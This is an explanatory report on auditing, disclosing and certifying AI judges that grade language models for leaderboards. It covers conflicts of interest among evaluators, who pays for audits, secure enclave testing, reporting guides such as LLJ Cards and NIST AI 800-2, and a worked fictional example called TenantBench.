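Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation. One checklist question is whether anyone on the evaluation team also holds a job at the system provider, or at one of its direct competitors, during the evaluation. Bak-Coleman points out that someone who left the provider last month, recently finished consulting for it or is considering a job offer from it could truthfully answer no. By contrast, the scientific journal *PNAS* asks about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

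According to Bak-Coleman, one of the evaluators on METR's recent assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job, but the checklist still recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman cites the disclosures section of METR's own report, so METR appears to have disclosed the talks even though the checklist question didn't require it. A former OpenAI employee also worked on a METR report that covered OpenAI, and that report's checklist didn't mention the earlier job.

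For a judge audit, the contract could require auditors to disclose any jobs, consulting work and job offers from the past four years at any developer in the ranking. It should also bar them from discussing jobs with those companies until the report is out. Anyone who already has an offer from one of them should work on something else.

Bak-Coleman also thinks the clause is too lenient about family, friends and colleagues. In an invented example, a founder of an AI company gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and starts an evaluation group that later assesses the company. No specific question on the checklist would catch this. Under the stricter rules for accountants that SE Gyges cites, having lived with or dated somebody at the client would generally count as a conflict.

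**Donors with a stake.** In the same example, the siblings' father has invested in the company and funds the evaluation group through his charity. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 allows such undisclosed stakes, and that the pattern is common in practice: billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities that support evaluators, and staff move between all three. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell.

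Bak-Coleman expects defenders to reply that some donors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold their shares. These steps remove some of the personal gain, but the criticism is about how the whole structure looks to an outsider. METR's own policy uses a similar test, which is whether a reasonable person would trust the assessment less after learning the details. The two posts document many connections but don't show that any of them changed a finding.

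An evaluator may also soften its report so that the company will give it access again. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 can't deal with this, and disclosure wouldn't help much, since nearly every evaluator that depends on a company's cooperation has the same conflict.

A judge's auditor is in a better position here because it can often buy access to a commercial judge like any other customer, and download an open-weight one. It still needs the operator's stored answers and verdicts, so the contract could guarantee access for three audits in advance, or require the operator to give the next auditor the same access. An operator who disliked the first report would then gain little by replacing the auditor.

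### The open letter of September 2026

The Forum went further in an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), after several AI companies had called for outside evaluators to work inside them. More than 200 people have now signed it, among them the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and Micah Hill-Smith, the chief executive of Artificial Analysis. All of them signed in a personal capacity. The letter has five conditions:

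1. Evaluators keep full editorial control. Frontier AI companies don't own or govern them, do no other significant business with them, and don't make payment depend on the findings.
2. Companies bring in several organisations with different expertise and let them explain where they disagree.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings, evidence and terms of access. The company gets only a time-limited redaction process, which it can use to protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security and public safety.
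4. Companies don't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions. Evaluators have protection against lawsuits, and funding that they can count on whatever they find.
5. Evaluators have the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

The first condition covers frontier AI companies in general, so it partly closes the gap that Bak-Coleman found in section 2.2. A minority investment like Anthropic's in Goodfire might still fall outside it. The fourth condition should cover a company that cuts off an evaluator's access out of spite, although the letter mentions only lawsuits and funding.

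The exception for intellectual property could be large, since a company could say that much of its technical evidence would be useful to its competitors. An AI judge's auditor should therefore insist on a list of what counts as confidential instead of relying on a general phrase.

OpenAI's current arrangements don't meet the fifth condition. Its four outside assessors get "some of the same internal resources" as its researchers, depending on what each assessment needs. Mowshowitz argues that this falls short of Sam Altman's public pledge to give evaluators employee-level access. But auditing a judge rarely requires such broad access, because an auditor who can see every verdict on the leaderboard has little use for the operator's internal chat.

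### What one evaluator discloses

Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* shows what AEF-1 can produce in practice. In 2025, 32% of Transluce's revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. Transluce received nothing directly from AI developers themselves. As of November 3, 2026, it had carried out no paid evaluations, though it may do them in future if both it and the developer disclose the payment. It holds no shares in AI developers.

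Employees of two AI companies supplied 38% of an independent evaluator's revenue. Few readers would have guessed this, which is a good argument for publishing the figure. Suppose Transluce audits an OpenAI judge that ranks Claude against GPT models. Transluce's donors have more to gain from a report that helps Anthropic. Transluce's policy covers funding from the developer's immediate competitors and their employees, so it would have to disclose that funding with the results. Readers could then look more closely at any finding that favoured Claude.

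The policy still has two weaknesses for this kind of work. The percentages count only donors who worked for a developer when they gave, so they leave out outside investors and founders who have left but kept their shares. The minimum rule on shareholdings bars people only from evaluating a developer in which they have a significant interest. Someone with a large holding in Anthropic could still test OpenAI's judge, unless Transluce decided that the conflict required further steps. In an audit of a ranking, the bar should apply to shares in any ranked company.

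Transluce is also one of the four assessors that OpenAI chose two weeks after the policy's last update. The next version of the policy should show whether OpenAI paid for that work.

### Who pays

The simplest arrangement is for the audited company to pay. The open letter allows this as long as the fee doesn't depend on the findings, and Stan Ventures reports that OpenAI follows that rule when it compensates outside assessors with money or subsidised computing. But an auditor that wants to be rehired still has a reason to please the client. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recall that the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its books, and ignored signs of fraud.

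An operator that pays its auditor directly can reduce this pressure by depositing the full fee with a third party at the start and agreeing to change auditors after a set number of years. An auditor has less reason to be lenient with a client that can't rehire it.

Koivula and Tlaie propose that the industry pay into a common fund. Each leading company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Assessors would rotate between companies and have a protected way to report interference.

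A fund for auditing judges could be much smaller. Ten ranked developers could cover the $15,500 audit in the earlier budget for $1,550 each, or $6,425 each with physicians as graders. No single developer would be the auditor's client, which suits a ranking because the developers' interests conflict. But a judge that is lenient with everyone would raise all their scores, so people who use the rankings should have a say in how the fund spends its money.

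The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes making the US government the intermediary between companies and auditors. Companies that opt in would pay fees to a federal clearinghouse, which would accredit auditors and assign one to each job. Companies would no longer choose their own auditors, but they could still decline to take part, as with any voluntary audit. The paper also warns of growing partisan influence on federal agencies, which might affect a clearinghouse run by one.

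An auditor funded by philanthropy doesn't depend on its client for money, but it does depend on its donors. METR relies on donations and has never accepted money from AI companies, although it uses a significant amount of free tokens, the units in which AI companies usually charge for the use of their models. A judge's auditor can avoid relying on free tokens, because running a judge costs so little that the auditor can pay for it. A bigger problem is the funding itself, which Koivula and Tlaie consider unpredictable and insufficient. A donor worried about catastrophic risks may also not care whether a leaderboard for legal software is fair.

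Governments can fund auditors too, and they can sometimes force companies to cooperate. METR gets a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. A draft EU rule would spell out the access that the European Commission can demand when it evaluates general-purpose models. According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, this includes model weights (the numbers that a model learns in training), hosting infrastructure and every level of access that a provider gives its own employees. These powers would apply to the maker of a judge, but they probably wouldn't cover a leaderboard operator's prompt, parser or human grades.

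For a commercial leaderboard, a pooled fund looks like the best of these options, and the sums are small enough for developers to set one up without waiting for a law. When a hospital or government department is about to buy a product because of its score, the buyer should pay for the audit.

### What the auditor needs to see

The auditor needs much more than the final scores, but most of it is ordinary data that the operator should have kept anyway.

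| What the auditor needs | What it is for | What can stay out of the public report |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's exact version and settings, with the dates of any changes | Checking that the operator validated the judge it now uses | Nothing |
| The judge's prompt and the rubric | Re-running the judge, and looking for vague or faulty criteria | Criteria that give away answers to live questions |
| Every raw reply and the verdict taken from it | Finding bias, unreadable replies and unexplained exclusions | Passages that repeat live questions or private data |
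| The parser's code | Checking that it reads verdicts correctly | Passwords and unrelated code |
| Each human grader's labels and instructions | Recalculating the judge's error rates, and seeing where people disagreed | Graders' names, and labels for live questions |
| A sample of questions and answers, with any source documents | Collecting new human grades | Live questions, patients' details and dangerous information |

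The auditor can't trace a parser's mistakes without the raw replies, as Yang, Hou and Yang's debate experiment showed.

The auditor must also choose the sample. If the operator picks 200 answers out of 10,000, it can leave out the embarrassing ones or have people quietly correct the verdicts before handing them over. To prevent both, the operator first sends the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of the complete file of answers and verdicts. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The auditor names the 200 answers, picked at random from a list of item numbers, only after receiving the fingerprint. When the file arrives, the auditor computes the fingerprint again and checks that it matches.

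The fingerprint doesn't prove that the file was genuine to begin with. The auditor can test that by running the judge again on some of the answers. If the new verdicts differ from the stored ones much more often than two ordinary runs differ from each other, the operator needs to explain why.

An auditor usually doesn't need the judge's weights, because it can measure errors from the verdicts alone. It also doesn't need training records unless it suspects that a ranked model learned from the judge's answers. In that case, that model's developer has to be a party to the contract, because the operator doesn't have those records.

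Some secrecy is reasonable, but the operator should have to justify it item by item. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* asks evaluators to publish enough detail for others to repeat the work where feasible. A question in a live test may have to stay secret until the operator retires it, but the operator can still publish the judge's error rate on that test.

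### Testing a judge without exposing the test

When the judge runs on its maker's computers, the auditor has to send over its human-graded answers to test it, and the maker could keep them and train the next version of the judge on them. The judge would then do better on later audits without becoming a better judge. If the maker also has a model in the ranking, the maker would have seen the questions as well.

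A company can promise not to store the data. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports Anthropic's statement that outside evaluators of its models use settings that prevent the company from retaining their content. This is easy to do and probably good enough for most leaderboards, but the auditor has to trust the company to keep its promise.

With an open-weight judge, the auditor can avoid the problem by running a copy on its own computers. A commercial maker will rarely allow that, because anyone who obtained the weights could use the model for free.

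Google DeepMind (2026) described a way around this in August, which it calls double-blind evaluation. The company doesn't see the test, and the evaluator doesn't see the model's weights. Both go into a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. For an AI judge, the arrangement could work as follows:

1. The auditor and the judge's maker agree on a program that runs the judge on the test answers and compares its verdicts with the human grades. Both sides read the code.
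2. The enclave loads the program and produces a signed fingerprint of it. Each side checks that the fingerprint matches the code it approved.
3. The maker sends the judge's weights in encrypted form, and the auditor sends the answers and human grades the same way. Each side gives its decryption key only to the enclave.
4. The program runs and releases only what the two sides agreed on, such as the counts of right and wrong verdicts for each developer.

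Google DeepMind used this method with its Gemini models. OpenMined, the nonprofit that supplied the software, gives its own account in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute had tried the method in 2024, but only with public stand-ins: the old model GPT-2 and part of an open biology dataset. The 2026 pilots were the first to protect material that both sides wanted to keep secret.

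The method has two limits for auditing judges. First, Google's enclave runs on Google's own cloud, so an outside evaluator has to trust the hardware and the signed fingerprint more than it would if a neutral party hosted the enclave. Second, the fingerprint shows which program ran, but not whether the judge inside is the one that grades the leaderboard. The auditor can check this by sending a few hundred harmless answers to both the enclave and the public service and comparing the verdicts.

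The agreed output can also limit the audit. If only the totals leave the enclave, the auditor can't read the judge's explanations or notice if the parser misread them. The auditor should ask for the full replies, encrypted so that only it can open them. The replies would reveal very little about the judge's weights.

This much effort makes sense for a judge that grades answers about biological weapons, for example, where a leak could be dangerous. An operator ranking travel chatbots can rely on a no-storage agreement and replace its test answers every year.

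### Why access isn't evidence

An auditor can have good access and still prove very little. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make sure the access AI companies have promised produces useful results.

METR had unusually deep access when it assessed Anthropic's research, yet it reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remained quite uncertain about what it meant. Publishing all of the redacted evidence would have helped readers, but it wouldn't have resolved that uncertainty.

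Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends building an assessment around specific claims that the evaluator tries to verify or disprove. For example, an auditor could test the claim that a judge rejects at least 80% of wrong answers from each ranked developer. The auditor would then know what evidence to collect, which a vague claim like "the judge is reliable" doesn't make clear.

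Suppose the auditor gathers 100 wrong answers from one developer's model, and the judge fails 85 of them. The margin of error is about seven percentage points, so the true rate could be as low as 78%, and the audit hasn't established the claim. If the judge fails 340 out of 400, the rate is the same but the margin is 3.5 points, and the claim holds. If the model is right 80% of the time, the auditor would need about 2,000 random answers to find 400 wrong ones. At $5 a grade, grading each answer just once would cost $10,000 for that one developer. Even with access to all the operator's files, the auditor couldn't establish the claim unless someone paid for the grading.

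Apollo also warns that embedded evaluations may not achieve much if evaluators have too few resources or their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. To address both problems, the contract for a judge audit should set the grading budget after the parties have agreed on the claims, and state what the operator will do if a claim fails, such as correcting the scores, replacing the judge or suspending the ranking. An operator that decides this only after seeing which companies would drop in the ranking will be under pressure to do nothing.

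## Publishing and certifying the result

Readers need to know what an audit found, but benchmark operators often say only that their judge agrees strongly with people, which leaves out nearly everything a reader would need to check the claim. Researchers and government bodies published several guides to better reporting in 2026. Certifying a judge goes further than reporting on it, because the certifier vouches for the judge.

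### The 45 questions in LLJ Cards

*LLJ Cards*, from September 2026, is entirely about AI judges. It follows the example of model cards, the short documents in which developers describe a model's uses and limits. Chehbouni and colleagues divide 45 questions among five cards, which the people running a judge fill in themselves.

| Card | Questions | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Context | 1–9 | Where the judge will be used, on what kind of answers, for which readers, and who is running it |
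| Evaluation criteria | 10–18 | What the score should measure, who chose the criteria, and what they miss |
| Prototyping | 19–27 | The trial phase, including every model and prompt tried and the reason for stopping |
| Pipeline | 28–37 | The final judge's version, settings, cost and prompt, and how its replies become scores |
| Evaluation | 38–45 | Evidence that the scores are valid, plans for maintenance, and the harm that wrong scores could do |

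The context card exists because the same judge can be adequate in one setting and dangerous in another. A bad summary of a patient's records, for example, matters far more than a bad summary of a book review. The card also includes questions about the backgrounds of the judge's users. Chehbouni and colleagues cite research in which people familiar with gang activity labelled data very differently from people who weren't.

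Users should settle the evaluation criteria before they think about the judge. Otherwise they may measure whatever a language model can grade easily. One question is whether anybody should be evaluating the concept in the first place.

The prototyping card is probably the most useful one for a leaderboard. The operator uses it to report every prompt they tried, with the results, which makes it harder to publish only the most flattering one. They also report whether the trial data included hard cases and why they decided the judge was good enough.

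Much of the pipeline card is basic record-keeping that people often neglect. Chehbouni and colleagues criticize studies that name their judge only as "ChatGPT", because nobody can repeat a study without knowing the judge's version and settings. If the judge is a commercial model, the card also records whether the user offers an open-source alternative.

The evaluation card is meant to discourage people from treating a judge as proven because an earlier study found that it worked. That study may have used different questions, so the card calls for new evidence. It also calls for results broken down by group.

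The cards have no pass marks, so an operator that compared its judge with people on only 20 answers could honestly answer yes to "Have you tested your LLJ for validity?" The context card covers who funds the judge's use, but none of the 45 questions covers whether the judge's maker has a model in the ranking. Chehbouni and colleagues warn that the framework may not suit every use. An operator of a public ranking should add the judge's error rates for each developer's models and the commercial interests of the judge's maker. Few readers will get through 45 answers, so the completed cards work best as an appendix to a much shorter disclosure.

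### The guidance from NIST and the International Network

On January 30, 2026, the US standards agency NIST released a draft of AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. NIST invited comments until March 31 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft is voluntary guidance for technical staff who evaluate AI, and it covers choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft advises evaluators to qualify their claims and consider publishing results for individual questions as well as totals. The draft also lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice.

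More specific advice on AI judges comes from the group of ten governments' AI institutes that met in Seoul in July. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* builds on the NIST draft and is meant for outside evaluators. Its main advice on judges is as follows:

- **Decide deliberately whether to automate.** Automatic grading can push evaluators towards things that a machine can score easily, and away from what they wanted to measure.
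- **Compare the judge with people.** Evaluators should check its verdicts against human ones on a representative sample. They can also use several judges or rubrics, or prediction-powered inference.
- **Grade every model the same way.** A comparison should use one rubric and one grader throughout, even if evaluators adapt the test prompt to each model.
- **Keep the judge's logs.** Evaluators should store the judge's work as well as the tested model's, along with the model version, the provider, the prompts, the settings and the exact version of the code.

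The provider belongs on that list because two cloud companies can run the same model differently. One may compress it to save money and so change its behaviour. The Network makes this point about the models under test, but it applies equally to a judge.

In the same document, the Network also advises evaluators to keep the data for adjusting a test separate from the data for the final result. It suggests using 70% to 80% of the items for adjustment as a starting point, but notes that the number of items matters more than the percentage. A 70% to 80% share would be a poor choice for a judge's human reference set, because only 100 to 150 of 500 graded answers would remain for measuring the judge's errors. If a fifth of those answers were wrong, the judge's specificity would be estimated from only 20 to 30 answers. An operator choosing between a few prompts could easily adjust the judge on 100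 answers and keep 400 for measuring its errors.

An operator could follow all this advice and still publish very little. The Network tells evaluators to retain full logs, which they can do without releasing them. It doesn't specify how large a representative sample should be or how well the judge must agree with people. It also doesn't cover the interpretation of results, tests of safeguards, or most of the special problems of testing AI agents. AISI, the UK institute, says the Network's next guidance will focus particularly on agents.

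NIST doesn't appear to have finalised AI 800-2 as of early December 2026, and the Network's document still links to the January draft. An operator that says it follows AI 800-2 should therefore give the date of the version it used and call it a draft. NIST is also taking comments until February 22 on a separate draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), about measuring how much AI adds to what people can do.

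### What commenters asked NIST to change

NIST said it didn't plan to publish the comments it received on AI 800-2, but several groups released their own. The groups raise different problems, all of which affect what a judge's operator should disclose.

The Princeton researchers want evaluators to treat repeated runs as a basic requirement and to publish how much the results vary. They tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, running each task five times. A system that succeeds 70% of the time may fail on the same tasks every time or on different ones. The average doesn't show which, and only the predictable failures can be fixed one by one. Likewise, if a judge misreads the same ten answers in every run, the operator can look at those answers and perhaps repair the rubric.

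They also found that grading errors can distort other measurements more than they distort accuracy. On a customer service test called τ-bench, some answer keys were wrong, so systems that had confidently solved a task looked overconfident. When the researchers used only tasks without known grading errors, nearly every system scored better at predicting its own failures. An AI judge could cause the same problem. Suppose a model is 95% sure of each answer and gets 95 out of 100 right. If the judge wrongly fails ten of the right ones, the model will seem to be right only 85% of the time, and so overconfident.

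The *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) comes from the National Fair Housing Alliance and 17 other civil rights and civil society groups. The Alliance tried out the draft guidance by testing whether language models steer homebuyers towards different houses because of race. It found that the evaluation could break if the provider withdrew the judge model, and asked NIST to recommend a written plan for replacing the judge. Staff who checked the raw data by hand also found invented content and faulty prompt templates that the automated scoring had missed.

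NFHA worries more about what evaluators choose to measure. If nobody tells a judge to look for racial steering, it may grade every answer accurately by its rubric and still give a discriminatory model a high score. The groups want tests in areas such as housing and lending to check explicitly for discrimination and to report results by race, sex, disability and other protected characteristics.

The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) points out that evaluation results are increasingly used for credentials, regulatory compliance and insurance. It asks NIST to address evaluation for certification and to remember that many people who use the results have no technical training.

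### A model disclosure

The example disclosure below is for TenantBench, a fictional benchmark that ranks three models on 1,300 questions about home leases. Company A made both the judge, J-4, and one of the ranked models.

| Item | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| Use | Ranks models on English-language questions about home leases. It doesn't show that a model can safely advise tenants without supervision. |
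| Judge | J-4, version of September 2, 2026, on Company A's own service, at temperature zero, with prompt 3.1, rubric 2.0 and parser 1.4 |
| Interests | Company A also made Model A. No ranked developer funds TenantBench. |
| Choice of prompt | The operator tried four prompts on 120 other answers. An appendix gives the results for all four. |
| Human grades | Three housing advisers graded 300 random answers from each model without seeing the model's name. All three agreed on 86% of answers, and the majority decided the rest. |
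| Agreement with people | 91% overall, with a kappa of 0.74 |
| Repeat runs | Two runs gave different verdicts on 2% of answers. |
| Unreadable replies | 14 out of 3,900. The operator asked again and got a verdict each time. |
| Auditor | A university group drew the sample and calculated the error rates. The operator had no power to edit its report. A completed AEF-1 checklist is in the appendix. |
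| Withheld | Questions and rubrics, until June 2027 |
| Replacement judge | An open-weight model has graded the same answers and will take over if Company A withdraws J-4. |
| Next review | March 1, 2027, or earlier if the judge, prompt or rubric changes or another developer joins |

The results for each model go in a table of their own. The corrected scores come from tuned prediction-powered inference.

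| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers that the judge passed | 228 of 240 | 228 of 240 | 195 of 210 |
| Wrong answers that the judge failed | 39 of 60 | 51 of 60 | 75 of 90 |
| Judge's pass rate on the other 1,000 answers | 84% | 79% | 71% |
| Corrected score | 80.5% ± 3.7 | 80.0% ± 3.3 | 70.6% ± 3.9 |
| Rank | Joint first | Joint first | Third |

Despite 91% agreement and a kappa of 0.74, the judge caught only 65% of Model A's wrong answers, compared with 85% of Model B's. That 20-point difference has a margin of error of about 15 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The judge put Model A five points ahead of Model B, but the corrected gap is half a point, with a margin of error of about five points, so the operator reports a tie. Model C is more than nine points behind both, a gap larger than the margin of error.

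Publishing this would add very little cost. At $5 a grade, the 2,700 human grades would cost $13,500, but the auditor needs those anyway. Once the audit is done, filling in the disclosure might take an afternoon.

The operator should also release a file with one row for each of the 3,900 answers. Each row would give the model, a question number, the judge's verdict and any human verdicts. Anyone could then recalculate the error rates and check the corrected scores without seeing the questions.

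### What to keep secret

TenantBench withholds its questions so that developers can't train their models on them. The Network warns that even training on a benchmark's format may raise a model's score, and suggests keeping the questions or answers private.

Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reports that NIST's AI Technology Evaluation uses exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, the programme keeps models from seeing the test data in advance and starts with models that work with both images and text.

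There is also a case for withholding the judge's prompt. If J-4 is for sale, a developer that has the prompt can rebuild the TenantBench judge, run it on its own lease questions and train its model on the verdicts. In the human-graded sample, J-4 passed 249 of Model A's answers, and 21 of those were wrong. Training on such verdicts would reward about one wrong answer for every 11 right ones. The model could learn to write the kind of wrong answer that J-4 misses, which would raise its score without improving its advice.

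However, outsiders have good reason to want to see a judge's prompt, because the judge's accuracy can depend heavily on it, as the RAND results showed. Transcripts can be just as informative. When the Princeton team had a language model check full records from the customer service test, it found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation, which final scores alone would not have shown.

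The operator has little reason to hide a general prompt, such as an instruction to check whether an answer meets a given criterion, because any developer could write something similar and would probably get similar verdicts. The rubrics for live questions contain the answers, so the operator should keep them secret along with the questions, give the auditor both, and set a date for releasing them. It can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the withheld files at the start so that readers can later confirm that nobody changed them.

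Fresh human grades are a better defence than a secret prompt against training on the judge's verdicts. If a developer trains its model to score well with J-4, the judge will pass more of that model's wrong answers. Human graders will still fail them, and the disagreement will appear in the model's error rates. This works only if the operator collects new human grades for each new model.

### What a certificate would have to state

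A certifier decides whether a judge is good enough, a decision that a disclosure leaves to readers, so a certificate has to state precisely what it covers. The certificate below is for TenantBench.

| The certificate states | Example | The problem with a vaguer version |
|---|---|---|
| The exact judge | J-4 of September 2, 2026, on Company A's service, with prompt 3.1, rubric 2.0 and parser 1.4 | "J-4" might seem to include next month's update. |
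| The task and use | Pass or fail grading of English answers about home leases, for a public ranking | The judge may be much worse on commercial leases or in Spanish. |
| The models it may grade | Model B and Model C, in named versions | Error rates can differ between models. |
| The error rates | Passes at least 85% of correct answers and fails at least 70% of wrong ones from each model, with 95% confidence | Nobody can check a claim that a judge is "accurate". |
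| The expiry date | March 1, 2027, or any change to the judge, prompt, rubric or parser | Readers may rely on a result that no longer holds. |

Model A is missing because J-4 caught only 65% of its wrong answers, below the required 70%. The certifier would have to refuse to certify the whole ranking, and a certificate that left out Model A would be useless to the operator. The operator could try another prompt or judge and pay for a new test. It could also publish the ranking without a certificate, because the corrected scores rely mainly on the human grades and remain sound even though the judge missed the 70% requirement.

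A judge could meet the minimum rates and still favour one developer, for example by catching 95% of another developer's wrong answers but only 71% of theirs. The certificate therefore also needs a limit on the difference between models. A small limit takes a lot of data to verify. J-4's results for Models B and C are less than two points apart, but with 60 and 90 wrong answers the certifier can rule out only a difference of more than about 14 points. Reducing the margin of error to five points would take around 390 wrong answers from each model, and thousands of human grades to find them.

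The required rates should depend on what happens when the judge is wrong. The Princeton researchers point to aviation, where, before entering service, a system must meet reliability targets that depend on how serious a failure would be. They also distinguish between a system that helps a person and one that acts alone. An accuracy of 90% may be enough for the first and too low for the second. A certificate for a judge that looks for unsafe medical answers should therefore state whether a person reviews its verdicts. The certifier can then check whether the judge meets the required rate with a statistical test like the one for the hospital.

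The Network's guidance doesn't set minimum rates for passing, so each certifier would have to choose its own. An operator could then pick the certifier with the lowest rates.

### Who checks the certifiers

Work by three organisations could help with this problem, but all of it needs adapting for AI judges. AVERI and Fathom designed their proposals for AI developers, and the Ada Lovelace Institute studied the people who do assurance work (checking AI systems and companies).

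AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, is a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of leading AI companies. In January 2026 it proposed four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit of a company's safety and security can provide. Level 1 is a time-limited audit of particular systems, similar to the outside testing that companies already allow. At Levels 2 and 3, the auditor sees progressively more and relies less on trust. Level 4 is continuous verification that should work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor, and is meant to be strong enough to support an international treaty.

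A judge's certificate could have levels as well. At the lowest level, the certifier would recalculate the results from the operator's own files. At a higher level, it would draw a random sample itself, check the file's fingerprint to make sure the operator hadn't altered it, and collect its own human grades. At the top level, it would also pick live verdicts throughout the year, without warning, and have people grade them. The level would help readers interpret the error rates, since a specificity of 85% is less convincing if the operator chose the answers the judge was tested on.

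AVERI also proposes a body to oversee the auditors. The US Congress created one for accounting in 2002, after the Enron scandal. This body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, inspects accounting firms' work and can penalise them. A similar body for judge audits could check a few completed audits each year by having new people grade some of the same answers and comparing the results. This would be much easier than reviewing an opinion about a company's safety culture, because the answers and verdicts would still be on file.

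Fathom, another American nonprofit, argues that evaluators need evaluating. It has campaigned for governments to license private "independent verification organizations", which would check AI developers against goals the government sets. The government could withdraw a licence from an organisation that did poor work.

If an authority licensed auditors of AI judges, it could test applicants by giving each one a judge with a known fault. For example, the judge might mark as correct 35% of one developer's wrong answers and 15% of another's. An applicant with 60 wrong answers from each developer would detect this bias only about three times in four, however competent it was. With 150 from each, it would succeed about 98% of the time. The authority would therefore have to supply enough answers for a failure to be good evidence of incompetence. It should also include some unbiased judges, to catch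 applicants who report bias in every judge they test.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, has examined what it would take to turn AI assurance into a profession, with shared standards and recognised qualifications. Qualifications would help a hospital find somebody who understands sensitivity, specificity and sampling, but that person still couldn't tell whether a medical answer was right. Auditing a judge usually takes a team, so an accreditor should look at how the team recruits and checks its graders as well as its leader's qualifications. The accreditor should also leave room for academics, who developed many of the methods and may see no reason to join a new profession.

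### Objections to certification

**Certificates go out of date.** Judges change often, and providers withdraw them. A newer version needs its own certificate, because more accurate models aren't always more reliable. The Princeton team found that accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, while overall reliability barely improved. New models also join a ranking every few weeks, and the certifier has never tested the judge on their answers.

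An expiry date and monthly drift checks deal with part of this. The certifier also doesn't have to start again every time. When a developer joins TenantBench, people need to grade 300 of the new model's answers, which costs $4,500 at three grades each. That is affordable a few times a year, but a leaderboard that adds a model every week would spend $234,000 a year on grading. It would do better to publish its error rates and mark new models as provisional until people have graded enough of their answers.

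A certificate covers only the judge, but many readers will assume that somebody has approved the whole benchmark. TenantBench could have a certified judge and still ask the wrong questions, or have a rubric that ignores discrimination, which is the danger that NFHA describes. A certificate also hides the difference between a judge that barely passed and one that did very well.

Certifiers can reduce overreliance on the badge by allowing it only beside the stated use, error rates and expiry date, and by withdrawing it publicly when the judge changes. Some readers will still look only at the badge, so a full disclosure alone is better than a certificate that lacks one. A careful reader can at least use the disclosure to find the judge's weaknesses.

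**Certificates favour large firms.** Certification raises the same cost problem as compulsory audits. If buyers come to expect a certificate, small benchmarks without one could lose readers even when their judges are just as good. As with audits, it would help to require certificates only for high-stakes uses and accept a published disclosure elsewhere. Small operators that test similar subjects could also share a set of human-graded answers, though each would still need some human grades for its own questions.

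Certification could also strengthen the companies that make judges. If J-4 were the only certified judge for legal questions, the people who run other legal benchmarks would be tempted to adopt it, even though the certificate doesn't cover their questions. Any bias towards Company A's models would then spread to those benchmarks too. Developers might also train their models on J-4's verdicts, since so many scores would depend on it.

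Once a certifier has a set of human-graded answers, it can counter this cheaply by testing several judges on them, including an open-weight one. Running another judge on TenantBench's 900 graded answers would cost $13.50, even at 1.5 cents a verdict. The certifier could then publish every judge's error rate side by side, so operators would have more than one to choose from.

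## Running a public leaderboard that uses AI judges

A leaderboard turns thousands of verdicts into one ranking. That ranking depends on the judge, the formula that combines its verdicts, and the operator's rules about who can enter, how often, and which results appear, so even an operator that validates its judge carefully can publish a misleading ranking.

### From verdicts to ranks

The simplest score is a win rate, the share of comparisons that a model wins, with a tie usually counting as half a win. This works if every model faces the same opponents on the same questions. Otherwise, a model can score higher just by facing weaker opponents. Suppose model X wins 70% of its comparisons against opponents rated 900, while model Y wins 55% against opponents rated 1,100. Y is probably the better model.

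Elo and Bradley-Terry ratings allow for the strength of the opponents. Both assume that each model has a single strength, and that the gap between two ratings determines how often one model beats the other:

Chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time, and a lead of 400 means 91%. By this formula, X's rating is about 1,047 and Y's about 1,135. The Elo method adjusts the ratings after each comparison, so the same results in a different order can produce different ratings. The Bradley-Terry method finds the ratings that best fit all the results at once. This suits language models because a fixed version of a model doesn't improve with practice as a chess player does.

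Either method can make a judge's results look more certain than they are. Suppose two models are equally good, but the judge prefers answers with headings and therefore picks model A 55% of the time. After 10,000 comparisons, A leads by 35 rating points with a margin of error of about 7. That margin covers only random sampling error, so more comparisons will shrink it and make the false lead look more secure.

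Random mistakes instead shrink the gaps between ratings. If a model gives the better answer 75% of the time, its true lead is 191 points. A judge that picks the better answer only 80% of the time will give it 65% of the wins and a lead of 108 points. The operator should correct the win rate for the judge's errors before converting it to a rating. Without that correction, rating gaps from two judges aren't comparable.

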